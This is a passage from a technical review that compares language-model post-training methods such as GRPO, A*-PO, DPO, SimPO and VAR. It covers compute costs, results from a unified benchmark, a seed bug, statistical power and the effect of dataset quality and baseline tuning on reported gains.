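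Part of A*-PO's lead over GRPO comes from GRPO generating two responses per prompt in each pass, compared with A*-PO's one, and making twice as many updates. A*-PO also generates eight responses per prompt offline, so after E passes it has generated 8 + E responses per prompt, compared with 2E for GRPO. A*-PO therefore generates fewer responses only after more than eight passes. Its offline responses take less compute, however, because they need no gradients.

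A simple rule checked the answers in all these runs, so the times don't include running a reward model. If a reward model were used, A*-PO would have to score the eight reference responses to every prompt as well as the new ones. The times also exclude the search for good settings. Brantley and colleagues tried several numbers of reference samples and several values of the first β, and both affected accuracy. They then kept the same two values of β for every dataset and model size, which suggests that a new user might not have to repeat the search.

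DAR's resource use is probably much closer to GRPO's than to VAR's, because DAR uses the same kinds of model as GRPO and samples four responses per prompt. VAR's 42 minutes therefore can't be taken as typical of weighted fine-tuning in general.

### The same conditions for every loss

If a simpler loss gives equally good results, the method that needs the fewest resources is preferable. Comparisons are usually run by the methods' own developers, who each use different models, data and code. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove those differences by doing about 240 training runs in a single code base.

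The main comparison covers eight algorithms and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. All training runs used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the same optimiser, learning rate and schedule. The preference methods learned from pairs of solutions that the models had written themselves. Plain fine-tuning used the dataset's correct solutions instead, so comparing it with the preference methods changes the data as well as the loss.

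The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. It includes KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and SGRPO, a version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token. In the first four columns, an answer counts only if it is in the required format. The last column uses a looser rule for finding the answer.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
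| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

The ranking of the offline methods almost reverses when model size increases from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. SimPO moves from last to first and plain fine-tuning from first to last, but IPO stays ahead of KTO. Results at 3 billion parameters or fewer did not predict those at 7 billion, so Li advises developers to test methods at the size they plan to use.

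The 7-billion-parameter models used low-rank adaptation, while the smaller ones had all their parameters trained. To separate the effect of model size from that of training method, Li also trained 3-billion-parameter models with low-rank adaptation. SimPO's score was the same as with full training, and the scores for plain fine-tuning and DPO changed by 0.3 and 1.6 points. Model size therefore seems the more likely cause, though nobody ran full training at 7 billion parameters.

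Much of the reversal comes from formatting, as Li acknowledges. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 62.9% of problems under the looser rule and 10.7% under the strict one, so the scores at that size mostly measure whether the model writes answers in the required form. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first of the five methods under the strict rule and fourth under the looser one. The looser rule is also an imperfect measure of mathematical ability. SimPO scores lower under it, which can happen only if that rule sometimes picks the wrong number from an answer that the strict rule marks correct.

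The ranking at 7 billion parameters is also based on effectively one run per method. Li found that the software had ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so repeated runs of most methods were identical. When Li fixed this and retrained at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO's score fell from 51.2% to an average of 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, where SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points.

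SGRPO scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.6 points above plain fine-tuning and 8.9 above DPO. It used 2.8 processor-hours, compared with 0.23 for plain fine-tuning and 0.33 for DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, it used far more compute than DPO and scored slightly lower. Li suggests that online training is worth the extra compute once the model can solve enough problems to learn from its own successes.

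The advantage did not carry over to harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with five of the methods all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. With 5,000 problems, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods means very little. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's average.

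### Twenty versions of DPO

In a second experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, using five seeds for each. With 19 comparisons against DPO and the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 to get 0.26%. No loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

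| Loss | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO and that changing the loss brings negligible gains. The first conclusion is reasonable advice, but the evidence for the second is weak. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. By a standard power calculation, however, a loss whose results vary as much as DPO's would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. A real gain of 4 points, about what ORPO showed, would usually miss that threshold.

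IPO's lead over DPO may be real, since it won by 2.6 points here and by 3.2 in the corrected main comparison, where neither method varied much between seeds. It is puzzling that 12 of the 20 loss functions each ended with the same training loss under all five seeds, yet accuracy varied for all 12.

Li also ranks design choices by how much they change accuracy: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online versus offline data and 1 for the loss function. The figure for the loss function matches the 1.2-point gap between DPO, IPO and KTO before the seed correction, but the corrected gap was 3.2 points. The loss made a larger difference within online training, where SGRPO reached 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters and two other versions of GRPO reached 39.6% and 5.2%. The version that scored 5.2% clipped most of its updates, so its settings or code may have caused the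 low score.

SimPO's poor results may also depend on its settings. Li reports using published defaults for the 20 losses and lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With those values, SimPO's gradient weight starts at 0.62 and falls to 0.5 only when the tokens of the preferred response are, on average, about 150 times as likely as those of the rejected one. The loss would therefore keep pushing the two responses apart with almost the same weight throughout training. A larger β would reduce the weight much sooner.

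The experiments provide little evidence about reward exploitation because the online methods received automatically checked rewards and had no KL penalty, and the preference data came from maths solutions instead of human judgements.

### Broader benchmarks, and the data

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger benchmark that Li cites, compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs across a range of tasks, rewards and settings. According to Li, it used only one model size, so it could not have revealed rankings that change with scale. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* continues the work of Ahmadian and colleagues on simpler alternatives to PPO. It compares 16 algorithms, also with extensive searches over settings, which addresses a weakness of Li's study, its reliance on defaults.

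The data can matter as much as the loss, as Ivison and colleagues found in 2024. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept DPO's training settings fixed and changed only the dataset. Across 14 benchmarks, the average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, and for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.0 to 59.6. They then combined all five datasets and removed noisy and redundant examples. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks.

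In four of the five datasets, a separate reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the preference labels. The reward model may be wrong in some of the cases where they disagree, but the disagreement complicates any comparison between DPO and VAR, because the labels DPO trains on and the scores VAR uses can favour different responses in the same pair. A difference in their results may therefore come from the quality of the training signal.

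### How much tuning could explain

Li's study tested neither reward-weighted fine-tuning nor DAR. The closest method it included was plain fine-tuning on correct solutions, which does not use graded rewards. The evidence for VAR and DAR still comes mainly from the teams that developed them, who also chose the settings for the competing methods.

Xu and colleagues' PPO runs on programming problems showed that poor settings can lower a baseline's score by far more than most published leads. DAR's lead outside summarisation, for example, is only 2 or 3 points. Tuning the baselines better could plausibly remove a lead of that size, although better tuning might improve DAR too.

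VAR's DPO baseline may be weak because its learning rate was too high. Du and colleagues trained both VAR and DPO at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000005, while Li used 0.000001 for DPO. Batch sizes and data differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a rate five to ten times higher could explain why DPO's reward fell early in training. Running DPO at several lower rates would test this and would take little compute.

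A baseline's settings can also trade quality for speed. Brantley and colleagues ran GRPO with two responses per prompt. Using more might have made it more accurate but would have made it slower.

A fair test would tune every method with the same number of trial runs or the same processor time, then report results on new seeds with a judge not used in training. It should include weighted fine-tuning with all the weights set to 1 and with best-of-four filtering, to show whether graded weights add anything. Such a test can be inexpensive at small scale. Li's whole study used about 235 processor-hours and cost an estimated $705, and the code base lets researchers add an algorithm by writing one loss function. A test of RLHF would cost more because it also needs a reward model and an independent judge.
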